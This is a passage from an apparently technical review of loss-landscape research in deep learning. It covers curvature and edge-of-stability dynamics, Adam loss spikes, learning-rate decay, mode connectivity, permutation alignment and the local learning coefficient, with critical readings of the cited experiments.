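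dΣ/dt = (η²λ²/2 − 2)Σ

where t counts steps. The rod grows when λ exceeds 2/η and shrinks when it is below, which recovers the threshold. Rod Flow needs only gradients and products of the second-derivative matrix with vectors, whereas central flow has to solve an optimisation problem at each step.

Regis and Chewi compared the models on a simple feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. Both followed gradient descent far more closely than gradient flow did. Rod Flow was more accurate on the convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on the other two. However, Regis and Chewi started all the flows after the oscillations had become regular, so they did not test the onset of the edge of stability, which a researcher is most likely to report as a transition. They also note that the gradient occasionally spikes by orders of magnitude, which no smooth equation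 can follow.

The idea of the rod suggests a check that takes much less compute, which is to calculate the loss at the midpoint between consecutive weight settings. In the earlier toy run whose loss stayed at exactly 0.5 for two steps, the midpoints of those steps are (2, 0.5) and (1.75, 0.5), where the loss is 0 and 0.008. The plateau disappears, so it came entirely from oscillation. The check works well when the weights swing back at every step. Noise from small batches reverses less regularly, so a researcher would have to average the weights over many steps.

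### Curvature in language-model training

Language models usually train with Adam, which has a different threshold. Adam averages recent gradients with a coefficient β₁, so the displacement along a direction of curvature λ follows

xₜ₊₁ = [1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)λ]xₜ − β₁xₜ₋₁

At the threshold, x changes sign at each step and keeps its size, which gives λ = (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁). With β₁ = 0.9, that is 38/η. Adam also rescales each weight's step, so the relevant λ is the *preconditioned sharpness*, which accounts for this rescaling. Comparing ordinary sharpness with 2/η is therefore a poor test of whether Adam is stable.

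*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* links early loss plateaus to curvature. Its main experiments used LLaMA-style models with 93 and 170 million parameters. Warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, lasted 16 steps, and the peak rate ranged from about 0.0005 to 0.008. In every setting, the loss reached a plateau around the end of warmup, and spikes were higher at higher peak rates. Sharpness was very low at initialisation, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. It also fell this way in models with up to 530 million parameters.

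According to the paper, models begin in a sharp region and need a low learning rate until they leave it. The best warmup length did grow in proportion to the peak rate over most of the range, but it was 1,024 steps at both the highest rate and half that rate. The Muon optimiser produced similar spikes and plateaus, so the cause isn't specific to Adam.

The direction of cause and effect is less certain. The sharpness curves for the main experiments come from runs with a 16-step warmup, which were unstable. A high learning rate can push sharpness down, as in the catapult effect, so the instability might have caused part of the fall. A run at a much lower rate, compared at the same training time, would test this. If sharpness fell there too, the loss surface would be the more likely cause. The paper also tracks ordinary sharpness in these runs, while its stability condition uses preconditioned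 sharpness.

Measuring sharpness directly takes a lot of compute in large models. Kalra and colleagues instead measure *critical sharpness*, 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. They double or halve the length of the optimiser's proposed update until they have bracketed η_c, then narrow the interval. This usually takes five or six loss evaluations and no second derivatives.

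Critical sharpness measures curvature along the update rather than in the direction of highest curvature. For gradient descent on a locally quadratic surface, it is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues and can't exceed the ordinary sharpness. In small CIFAR-10 networks trained on the full dataset at each step, ordinary sharpness rose gradually to the threshold, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped. A researcher who measured only critical sharpness might have reported a sudden change in curvature, but the jump could mean only that the gradient had turned towards the direction of highest curvature.

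Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It fell rapidly at first, then rose through the rest of pre-training (4 trillion tokens) and a later stage (50 billion tokens). They describe this as the first evidence of progressive sharpening at this scale.

However, the learning rate was falling for almost the whole of that rise. OLMo-2's schedule would have lowered it to a tenth of its peak over 5 trillion tokens, but pre-training stopped at 4 trillion, when the rate was about a fifth of its peak. The threshold therefore rose about fivefold, then rose further as the later stage reduced the rate to zero. Kalra and colleagues expected sharpness to rise for this reason. In a smaller transformer, they found that preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed level while the rate was constant and rose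 when the rate decayed. The OLMo-2 result is good evidence that curvature rose in this run, but not that it would have risen with a constant learning rate. Continuing from one checkpoint without lowering the rate would help to separate the effect of further training from that of the falling rate.

The learning rate also enters their definition of a "pre-training basin". They compute an update from fine-tuning data and check whether a step of that size raises the loss on pre-training data. If it does, the model is leaving the basin. The result depends on the checkpoint, the data and the learning rate together, so the same checkpoint with the same data can stay in the basin at one learning rate and leave it at another. The measure is still useful for choosing a fine-tuning recipe. It suggested a mix with about 70% pre-training data, close to the 60% that gave the best compromise between mathematics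 and general knowledge in their training runs.

### Loss spikes under Adam

Adam can also produce loss spikes that recur long after warmup, even at a fixed learning rate. It keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and divides the update by √v. When gradients are small, v shrinks by a factor of about β₂ per step, so the effective learning rate grows. Eventually that rate crosses the stability threshold and the loss jumps. The large gradients during the spike raise v again, which lowers the effective rate, and the cycle restarts.

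The coefficient β₂ therefore affects the timing of the spikes. If the new gradients are negligible, the effective learning rate doubles in about 1,390 steps when β₂ = 0.999 and in 27 when β₂ = 0.95. A regular series of spikes could look like a series of learning stages when its timing partly reflects how quickly Adam's running average of squared gradients decays.

Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, mapped where such spikes occur. They used six small networks: transformers for modular division, modular addition and predicting characters in Shakespeare, two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and an autoencoder that reconstructs handwritten digits. Within each task, they varied only β₁ and β₂ and kept the same random seed. The boundary between runs with and without large recurring spikes was close to

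1 − β₂ = C(1 − β₁)^p

with p between 0.75 and 1.05. At a fixed β₁, the spikes occurred at higher β₂. For modular division, the fitted values were C = 2.21 and p = 0.92, which puts the boundary at β₂ ≈ 0.73 when β₁ = 0.9. The common choices of 0.95 and 0.999 are both on the side with spikes.

The shape of the loss surface also affects this boundary. On a one-dimensional quadratic loss, Tang and colleagues found p ≈ 3, far from the values for networks. Losses that grow faster than a quadratic, such as |x|ⁿ with n > 2, gave p close to 1. They then measured the networks' losses along Adam's update direction just before spikes and found a narrow quadratic centre with much steeper walls. In the division network, the wall began about 10⁻⁶ from the minimum, and a typical update was about 6 × 10⁻⁶ long, so a single step could reach it. On the walls, the loss grew roughly as the eleventh power of distance.

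The spikes thus depend on the optimiser and the surface, and on how long a step is relative to the width of the quadratic centre. Measuring sharpness at a single point would not detect the walls. The evidence is limited because each map used one seed and one learning rate, and the formula for predicting C from the steepness of the walls is an empirical fit. Spikes can also have other causes, such as low numerical precision.

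To test whether a spike was necessary for an ability that seemed to arrive with it, a researcher can restart training from a checkpoint shortly before the spike, keeping the same data order but lowering β₂ or the learning rate. If the spike disappears and the network still acquires the ability, the spike was not necessary.

### Loss drops when the learning rate falls

Many language models are now trained with a *warmup-stable-decay* schedule, which raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of training and then lowers it quickly. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and sharply during the decay. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains this by comparing the loss surface to a river valley that slopes gently down along the river and rises steeply on both sides. At a high learning rate, the weights move quickly downstream,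 but noise keeps pushing them up the hillsides. Lowering the rate lets them settle towards the river, and the loss then drops to reflect the progress they had already made downstream.

A short calculation gives the height on the hillside. Along a steep direction with curvature λ and gradient noise of variance σ², each step gives x → (1 − ηλ)x + ηg, where g is the noise. Once the variance V of x has settled, it satisfies

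V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²σ²

If η is well below the threshold, V is about ησ²/(2λ), and the extra loss ½λV is about ησ²/4. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore removes about 90% of this extra loss. The curvature λ cancels, so the steepness of the valley can't be inferred from the size of the drop. Wen and colleagues proved that the extra loss is proportional to η in a more general setting, assuming the surface has a straight river.

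One test of this picture used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. One run kept a constant learning rate for 25 billion tokens. Another branched off at 20 billion tokens and decayed the rate over the next 5 billion. The loss dipped in the middle, forming a valley, along the straight line between the constant run's checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, but it fell smoothly along the line from the 20-billion-token checkpoint to the decayed model.

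Both results fit the theory, but the dip is weak evidence for a river specifically, because averaging two noisy positions in any bowl also lowers the loss. In the batch-size experiments in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, and dividing the learning rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4 all gave almost the same loss curve. Dividing only the learning rate by 4 gave a different curve. A larger batch reduces gradient noise without shortening the steps, so most of the drop probably comes from noise rather than from the regular oscillation at the edge of stability.

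When a drop in loss or a new ability appears during decay, the matching check is to decay from several checkpoints:

1. Save checkpoints from the constant phase, before and after the suspected transition.
2. Continue from each one with the same kind of data, lowering the rate to the same final value over the same number of steps.
3. Compare the decayed models with one another.

If the decayed models improve smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, the sudden drop came from the schedule. If there is a jump between two neighbouring decayed models, removing noise does not fully explain what changed between their checkpoints. An ability that appears in every decayed model, even the earliest, was either already present but hidden by noise or easy to learn during decay. Plotting the losses before and after decay together helps show whether the noise adds a constant amount. If it does, the two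 curves should be parallel. A widening gap means that the hillside part is growing.

The check takes fairly little compute because the branches share the constant phase. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, producing decayed models at 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 steps took 53,750 steps in total. They found that the final loss changed little when decay took between 8% and 12% of training. But decaying just after a spike could raise the final loss by 0.01 or more, so a badly chosen checkpoint can create a false difference.

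Decay removes noise, but the weights also continue downstream while the rate falls. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on invented sentences about the residents of cities, where nearly everyone had the same name in some cities and names varied in others. The decayed model did better overall but worse on the predictable cities than a model kept at a constant rate. A researcher should therefore compare decayed models with each other, and not treat a decayed model as a cleaned-up copy of the checkpoint from which decay began. The data must also stay the same. OLMo-2's later stage changed the data mixture while lowering the rate to zero, so a gain during that stage could come from either change.

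### Rescaling the weights

All the checks so far concern how curvature arises during training, but Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that sharpness can also change without any change in what the network computes. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise, one can multiply the weights and bias leading into a unit by a positive number c and divide the weights leading out of it by c. This rescaling changes the curvature while leaving the outputs exactly the same.

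On the toy surface, this rescaling turns (1, 1) into (c, 1/c), with sharpness c² + 1/c². All these minima multiply the input by 1, yet the sharpness at (10, 0.1) is 100.01, about fifty times that at (1, 1). Rescaling can therefore make a good solution arbitrarily sharp, so high sharpness alone does not indicate how well the network will do on new data.

Measures based only on the network's outputs, such as test loss or the predictions themselves, avoid the problem because rescaling does not change them. Another option is to measure curvature relative to the size of each weight. If a changes by a fraction p and b by a fraction q, the toy loss near a minimum is about ½(p + q)², whatever a and b are. The largest curvature in p and q is 2 at every minimum, so rescaling does not affect this relative sharpness. Other transformations that preserve the function, such as mixing the units between two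 linear layers, would still change it. The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate the loss surface is. In theory, it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, although practical estimates of it may not.

Critical sharpness also varies between minima of the toy surface. Near a minimum, gradient descent's update points almost directly across the valley, so critical sharpness is again about a² + b². Adam's preconditioned sharpness varies too, but less. If the running averages match the current squared gradients, it is proportional to a + b, which increases about fivefold, from 2 at (1, 1) to 10.1 at (10, 0.1), while a² + b² increases fiftyfold.

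Which solution is flattest can depend on the measure. Kamber and Parhi give an example in which two matrices must multiply to a diagonal matrix with entries 11, 2 and 1. One solution splits the 2 unevenly, into ⅔ and 3. Measured by the largest eigenvalue, this solution is as flat as any can be, because the entry of 11 determines that eigenvalue. Under a measure based on the sum of the eigenvalues, only solutions with evenly balanced factors are flattest.

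Sweeping the learning rate cannot solve this problem, because a sweep changes which weights training reaches but not how sharpness depends on scale. The two earlier toy runs from (2, 0) learned the same function but ended at minima of different sharpness. Even if higher rates in a sweep on a real network give flatter solutions with better test accuracy, the flatness might be a by-product of the rate and not the reason for the accuracy.

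Sharpness is still the right quantity for predicting whether gradient descent can stay at a point, because gradient descent also depends on the scale of the weights. At η = 0.5, it can settle at (1, 1) but not at (2, ½), although both networks compute the same function. A direct way to test a claim about what a network has learned is to rescale some of its layers, check that the outputs are unchanged, and measure the curvature again. If this changes which of two networks is flatter, the flatness ranking reflects how their weights are scaled and cannot explain a difference in their behaviour.

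## Whether two solutions lie in the same basin

Curvature describes the loss surface around a single set of weights, but many claims about basins concern whether two trained networks ended in the same low-loss region. Researchers usually test this by measuring the loss along the straight line between their weights. If the barrier on that line is close to zero, the networks are *linearly mode connected*, and researchers commonly say that they share a basin.

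The barrier is

B = max L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

where the maximum runs over α from 0 to 1. It works better here than on lines from initial weights, because both ends have similar losses.

### Barriers on the toy surface

All minima of the toy surface ½(1 − ab)² compute the same function, but the barriers between them vary widely.

| Minima | Midpoint of the line | Barrier | Lowest possible peak on any path |
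|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, ½) | (1.5, 0.75) | 0.008 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) | (5.5, 0.55) | 2.05 | 0 |

The largest straight-line barrier is between two minima on the same curve, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The loss stays at zero along the curve between them, but the straight line leaves the curve, so the loss rises. Every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) has to cross a = 0, where the loss is ½. The straight-line test would place the two minima of each pair in different basins, although only the second pair has high loss on every path between them.

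The barrier of 0.008 is small but not zero, so the test also needs a threshold. The threshold varies between studies, and some measure the barrier in classification error instead of loss.

### Branching runs

Two networks trained from unrelated starting weights usually have a high barrier between them. To find out when a run settles on one basin, Frankle, Dziugaite, Roy and Carbin introduced branching runs in 2020:

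1. Train one network for k epochs.
2. Make two copies and train both to convergence, each with its own random data order.
3. Measure the barrier between the finished copies, and repeat for other values of k.

They found that the barrier disappears once k is large enough, and that k can be small compared with the full length of training. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) repeated the experiment with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and saw the loss along the line fall quickly as k increased.

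The result also depends on how the copies are trained. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained copies of small MNIST networks that shared only their initial weights. They evaluated 11 points on each line and counted two copies as connected if the barrier was below about 2 percentage points of error. The table gives the barriers on test data, in percentage points. The linear networks have no activation functions and were trained with batches of 1,024 images.

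| Network | SGD, η = 0.01 | SGD, η = 0.1 | Adam, η = 0.001 | Adam, η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Linear, 2 layers | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| Linear, 4 layers | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 47.74 |
| Linear, 8 layers | 0.06 | unstable | 73.78 | 68.22 |
| One hidden ReLU layer | – | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.86 |

The one-layer network is a useful baseline because its loss is convex, so no loss barrier can exist. The error barriers of 0.06 to 0.12 points in its row show how large an error barrier can be even when two solutions lie in the same basin.

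The four-layer network trained with Adam is the clearest example. Raising its learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 increases the barrier from 0.07 to 47.74 points, although the architecture, data and loss surface stay the same. Each barrier describes the surface between two particular endpoints. Whether this network's solutions share a basin therefore depends on the training recipe, and here they share one only at the lower learning rate.

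Warm-up also matters. Using it for the first 10 of 200 epochs cut the ReLU network's barrier under Adam from 2.86 to 0.23, which suggests that the first steps largely determine whether the copies separate.

The evidence on batch size is weaker. Altıntaş and colleagues say that changing it made no significant difference in preliminary experiments. In the two-layer linear network trained with Adam at the higher learning rate, however, the barrier was 0.11 with a batch size of 30,000 and 1.30 with 1,024. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the larger batch allowed only 2 updates per epoch instead of 59. It may have lowered the barrier because the copies took fewer steps, rather than because their gradients were less noisy.

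### Learning rate, batch size and noise

The learning rate can change the shape of the loss along the line between two runs even when no barrier separates them. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) studied model merging, which averages the weights of two networks to make a third. They measured the merge gain, the accuracy of the averaged network minus that of a single one.

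For their main experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 2,000 epochs at a constant learning rate and saved a checkpoint every 20 epochs. From each checkpoint, they trained two branches for 30 epochs while lowering the rate, then averaged the results. The median gain from averaging was 1.2 percentage points at a constant rate of 0.2 and 0.2 points at 0.01. Single networks reached about 75% accuracy at both rates, so equal accuracy did not imply similar surroundings on the loss surface.

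These runs used batches of 128. When Zhang and colleagues also varied the batch size, the gain rose with the learning rate for batches of 128 or 256 but fell for batches of 16. A researcher who swept the learning rate at only one batch size could have reached either conclusion, depending on which size they chose.

The curves lined up when Zhang and colleagues plotted the gain against the *effective noise scale*

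S = η / [B(1 − μ)]

where B is the batch size and μ the momentum. The factor η/(1 − μ) is the one that corrects training time for momentum, and dividing by B reflects the smaller gradient noise in larger batches. With μ = 0.9 and B = 128, S is about 0.016 at η = 0.2 and 0.0008 at η = 0.01. With B = 16, a rate of 0.025 already gives 0.016. As S increased, the merge gain rose to a peak and then fell, which explains the opposite trends: at a batch size of 16, the higher learning rates were already past the peak.

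Zhang and colleagues' second sweep makes it unlikely that training time, rather than noise, explains the pattern in merge gain. Training time could matter because a run at a learning rate of 0.2 covers twenty times as much of it per step as a run at 0.01. In the second sweep, they trained a DenseNet-121 on TinyImageNet with five batch sizes and four learning rates, using the same number of steps for every run. Training time then depended only on the learning rate, yet the merge gain followed the same pattern against S.

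The noise scale is still only a proxy. It leaves out weight decay, which also changed the merge gain in networks with normalisation layers. Using it to compare runs also assumes that the gradients are equally variable in all of them, which is not true if the runs use different data augmentation.

A small merge gain is also not evidence of a barrier. At low noise, the loss between the two branches was flat, but their internal activations were more alike, so averaging had less to combine. Low and high noise can therefore both give a small gain, for different reasons. To tell whether two networks share a basin, a researcher needs the loss along the whole line between them as well as the gain at the midpoint.

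Zhang and colleagues also varied the branching time. When the total number of epochs was fixed, branching later changed the loss along the line between the finished branches from a hill to a valley. This design partly guarantees that the hill disappears, because later branches have less time to move apart, and two branches that split at the final step would be the same network. The original branching procedure has a similar weakness when the total length of training is fixed, especially if the learning rate falls during the run. A fairer comparison gives every branch the same number of steps and the same learning-rate schedule after the split, as in Zhang and colleagues' main merging experiment. The valley is more informative than the disappearance of the hill, because a short branch does not guarantee that the midpoint will have lower loss than the ends.

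### Permuted and rescaled endpoints

The toy minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a barrier of 0.5 between them, but flipping both signs of the second turns it into the first and removes the barrier. Similarly, rescaling (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) removes the barrier of 2.05 between those two points. Neither the sign flip nor the rescaling changes what the network computes.

Larger networks have another symmetry, because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Suppose a network has two hidden units and its output is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. One solution has weights (1, 1) in the first unit and (0, 0) in the second, and another has (0, 0) in the first and (1, 1) in the second. At the midpoint between them, all four weights are ½, so the network multiplies its input by ½ and the loss is 0.125. Swapping the units in one solution makes the two solutions identical.

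In general, if P is a matrix that reorders the units of layer ℓ, the network computes the same function after the changes

W_ℓ → PW_ℓ, b_ℓ → Pb_ℓ, W_ℓ₊₁ → W_ℓ₊₁Pᵀ

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^55,109 possible orderings of the hidden units in a ResNet-50. A straight line between two independently trained networks therefore connects one arbitrary pair of endpoints out of a vast number of equivalent pairs.

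Ainsworth and colleagues looked for a better pair by reordering the units of one network to bring its weights as close as possible to those of the other. Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is NP-hard, but for one layer, with the others fixed, it is a standard assignment problem that computers solve quickly. Their weight-matching method goes through the layers in random order, finds the best ordering for each, and repeats until the orderings stop changing. This usually takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no training data.

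After alignment, a zero-barrier line connected two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. This supports an earlier conjecture that most SGD solutions lie in a single basin once one allows for permutations. But the evidence depends heavily on network width. Kiss and colleagues note that the zero barriers required networks 16 to 32 times wider than standard. In their own experiments, large barriers remained after alignment at standard and double width.

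Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no permutation can connect linearly. They conclude that linear connectivity comes from the training procedure, not the architecture. The single-basin conjecture is therefore a claim about the region of the loss landscape where SGD finds solutions.

If a barrier disappears after alignment, it was a result of how the units were ordered, but a barrier that remains is harder to interpret because the method may have missed a better ordering. Kwok and colleagues found that weight matching did not reduce the barriers in branching runs. The copies in these runs began with identical weights, so there was less reason to expect reordered units. Their internal activations also differed more when the barriers were higher. These results suggest that the copies had learned different functions, though Kwok and colleagues could not rule out a better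 alignment.

### Curved paths and entropic barriers

A curved path may avoid a barrier that the straight line crosses. With only two weights, no path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) stays below a loss of ½, but a second hidden unit makes a zero-loss path possible. The path starts with weights (1, 1) in the first unit and (0, 0) in the second. As t goes from 0 to 1, the first unit shrinks as (√(1 − t), √(1 − t)) while the second grows as (√t, √t). The first unit then regrows with negative signs while the second shrinks, ending at (−1, −1) and (0, 0). The loss stays at zero if the product of each unit's two weights is kept such that the two products always add up to 1.

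In real networks, researchers have to search for such paths. Di Carlo and colleagues used AutoNEB, which places a chain of points between two solutions. It moves the points as if springs joined them, while lowering the loss at right angles to the chain, and adds a point wherever the loss between two neighbours is too high. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, they found paths between independently trained solutions along which the loss was often lower than at the ends.

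These solutions share a basin if any low-loss path between them is enough to define one. Yet ordinary training rarely moves from one solution to another. Di Carlo and colleagues offer an explanation: the curvature across the path rose steeply away from the ends, even where the loss stayed nearly constant, and noisy training tends to drift away from high-curvature regions.

This is the same push towards lower curvature as in the central flow, with random noise in place of regular oscillation. Let y be the position along a valley and x the displacement across it, with loss ½g(y)x². The floor of the valley has zero loss everywhere, but its walls are steeper where g is larger. Noise of strength T keeps the weights off the floor, with an average x² of T/g. The average force along the valley is then

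−½g′(y)⟨x²⟩ = −½T g′(y)/g(y)

A slope of height ½T ln g(y) would produce this force, so the weights drift towards smaller g. Di Carlo and colleagues give the height as T ln g, which omits the ½ in the loss, but this doesn't affect the argument. They call the rise in this quantity an *entropic barrier*. In training, T is roughly proportional to η/B.

In this model, the chance of finding the weights at a given position is proportional to 1/√g, so doubling the curvature in one direction lowers it by only 29%. But the factors for different directions multiply, so doubling the curvature in 100 directions lowers the chance by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Di Carlo and colleagues found that the whole measured part of the curvature spectrum rose along a path, so a valley floor with no loss barrier could still be almost impossible to cross.

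They tested the drift directly by placing networks partway along a path and training them with SGD, moving the weights back onto the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted towards the nearer end, in one case even as the loss rose slightly. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, even when they compared the runs by training time. The rise in curvature is therefore a feature of the surface, but how strongly it confines a run depends on the optimiser's settings.

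The same effect appeared in their branching runs. For each line between two finished branches, they divided the highest loss by the lowest and did the same for sharpness. Loss varied more than sharpness between early branches, but less between later ones. Two branches can therefore pass the usual barrier test and still have a region of higher curvature between them. The two ratios measure different things, so comparing them does not show when curvature becomes the stronger influence. Di Carlo and colleagues also acknowledge that AutoNEB returns only one of many paths, and that another might have lower curvature.

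### Sensitivity to tiny changes

When branched runs use different data orders, every step adds new differences between them. Kwok and colleagues instead keep the data order fixed and make a single small change, which isolates how training amplifies an existing difference.

In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the weights at the start of training by about 0.01% of their initial scale led to a high barrier. The same change made after 0.5% of training led to a much lower barrier. Halfway through training, a change had to be about 10% of the initial scale to produce any barrier. A falling learning rate cannot explain the early gain in stability, because the rate was still rising during the first 2% of training.

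A longer warm-up and larger batches made the runs more stable, and Adam made them less stable. A wider, shallower network was the most stable of the variants, but changes made at the start of training still led to barriers, even with a longer warm-up. More training before a change does not always make runs more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT language models on a question-answering task, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers.

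In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a change of size 10⁻⁷ at different times and compared the two copies at later steps. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a large barrier appeared only if they made the change before about iteration 2,500 and compared the copies after that iteration. They describe this as a transition from a chaotic phase to a stable one. "Chaotic" is probably too strong, since small differences in a chaotic system grow exponentially at first, and Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in either distance or barriers.

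Zhou and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule in their main experiments, so the figure of 2,500 iterations could depend on it. A run at half the learning rate would test this. If the figure reflects a feature of the surface, it should rise to about 5,000, because the learning rate multiplied by the number of iterations would then be the same.

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) show how easily a learning-rate schedule can be mistaken for a stage of training. They trained a 77-million-parameter language model for 5,000 steps. At ten checkpoints, they changed the weights by one part in 100,000 and trained the original and altered copies on the same data for another 200 steps. They then measured the distance between the copies' next updates, relative to the size of the original's update. The distance was 0.960 for the checkpoint at step 2,000 and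 0.039 for the one at step 4,000. For the step-2,000 checkpoint, the copies also differed in their most likely next token at 35.7% of positions, although the validation loss hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the updates at step 2,000 as nearly independent. Two unrelated updates of equal size would be at right angles and about 1.41 apart, and runs with different data orders gave distances near 1.43. The updates at step 2,000 were 0.960 apart, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.54, so they still pointed in substantially similar directions.

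The learning rate followed a cosine schedule down to a tenth of its peak and was nearly four times as high at step 2,000 as at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, the final distance had a correlation of 0.984 with the learning rate and 0.640 with Liu and colleagues' sensitivity score.

An appendix compares pairs of checkpoints from three training runs, matched on step and with nearly equal learning rates and losses, but with sensitivity scores as different as possible. The checkpoints with higher scores had distances only about 0.003 larger at the median. The score therefore adds little information about distance once the step, learning rate and loss are known. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the learning rate and the stage of training, because it holds both fixed.

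Liu and colleagues also repeated the run with a learning rate 20% lower and still found a contrast, of 0.783 against 0.160. They conclude that the effect does not depend on the speed of optimisation. However, the lower rate followed the same shape of schedule, so the more sensitive checkpoint again had the higher rate. A better test would swap the rates, continuing the step-2,000 checkpoint at the rate from step 4,000 and the step-4,000 checkpoint at the rate from step 2,000. If the checkpoint with the higher rate is again more sensitive, the schedule explains most of the contrast. If the same checkpoint as before is more sensitive despite its lower rate, the region of the surface or the optimiser's stored averages would be more likely causes.

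None of these distances shows that the copies reached different basins, because Liu and colleagues did not measure the loss at points between them. Two networks in the same basin can take quite different updates and disagree on predictions where the top choices are nearly tied.

### Controls for direction

A feature on the line between two networks might also appear in any other direction. Kiss and colleagues give a good example of how to test this. They had found a small accuracy peak between aligned networks and wanted to check whether it depended on the second network, so they repeated the measurement with other targets for 50 pairs of wide ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10.

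The table gives the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points. The first column uses α = 0.1, chosen on the training data. The second uses the best α found by searching on the test data.

| Target | Fixed α | Best α on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned network | +0.181 | +0.227 |
| Same network without alignment | −0.073 | +0.056 |
| Random point at the same distance | −0.002 | +0.031 |
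| Aligned network with about half its weights reflected | −0.077 | +0.028 |

The random point controls for distance, but it spreads the movement evenly over all the weights. For the reflected network, a stricter control, Kiss and colleagues moved each weight exactly as far as before but reversed its direction with probability one half. The gain disappeared with both controls, which is strong evidence that it depends on the direction towards the other solution and not on a general benefit of moving the weights.

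The second column shows that choosing the best α on the test data gave a small gain even in random directions, so a peak of 0.03 points found that way would not be evidence of a real improvement.

Kiss and colleagues also used earlier checkpoints as endpoints. The peak was already present at epoch 60 of 250, and was often larger than at the end, so it does not require fully trained networks. But the learning rate at epoch 60 was still about 86% of its maximum, so part of the larger gain may come from averaging out noise. One could test this by training short branches from each early checkpoint with a falling learning rate, then aligning and mixing the resulting networks.

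Random directions can also be misleading when they are the main evidence for a basin. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random changes to the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For one Qwen model and a safety test, they established with 99% confidence that at least 90% of directions left the score unchanged at a given distance. Such a claim requires only 44 random directions without a failure, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 1%.

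Chen and colleagues then searched for the worst direction of the same length. The scores collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted, so the flat region in that direction was too narrow to measure on their grid.

Both results can hold because there are so many dimensions. Near a minimum, a random change of length r raises the loss on average by ½r² times the mean curvature over all directions, while the worst change of that length raises it by ½r² times the largest curvature. If a network has a million weights and only one direction is curved, the worst change raises the loss a million times as much as the average one. More random samples would hardly help to find that direction, because each would be almost at right angles to it.

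The flat floor also depends on the choice of measure. Chen and colleagues mainly scored answers as right or wrong, and such a score changes only when an answer changes. When they instead measured the likelihood the model assigned to the correct text, the surface was smooth and had no clear basin. They argue that thresholding alone doesn't explain the flat region, because models inside it often worded their answers differently and still got them right. Even so, the basin is mainly a feature of the benchmark score, and there could be a barrier in training loss where the score shows none.

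Neither extreme is the right direction for predicting what fine-tuning will do, so Chen and colleagues also measured scores along the lines from a Qwen model to three fine-tuned versions. The safety score behaved much as it did in random directions along the line to an official update trained on similar data. The flat region was narrower along the line to a version trained on a general instruction dataset. The safety score collapsed quickly along the line to a version trained for ten steps on harmful examples, while the other scores held up. The width of the basin around the same starting weights therefore depended on both the fine-tuning data and the ability they tested.

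## Training stages measured with the local learning coefficient

A basin's width depends on the direction of measurement, and a large network has too many directions to check them all. The local learning coefficient (LLC) summarises all directions in one number, which describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around a network shrinks as the limit on the loss gets stricter. Several studies track the LLC through training and treat the points where its curve levels off as boundaries between stages of learning. The positions of these boundaries can depend on the learning rate used in training and on the settings of the sampler that estimates the LLC.

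### The volume of nearby low-loss weights

Let V(δ) be the volume of weights near a minimum w* whose loss is at most δ above the minimum. As δ shrinks towards zero,

V(δ) ≈ c δ^κ [log(1/δ)]^(m−1)

The exponent κ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number, equal to 1 in simple cases. If the loss rises as x² in some direction, the low-loss weights extend a distance √δ in that direction, which adds ½ to κ. If the loss rises as x⁴, they extend δ^¼, which adds only ¼. A direction in which the loss never changes adds nothing. If the loss rises as x² in every direction, a network with d weights has an LLC of d/2. Flatter directions lower the LLC, and researchers call a minimum with many flatter directions degenerate.

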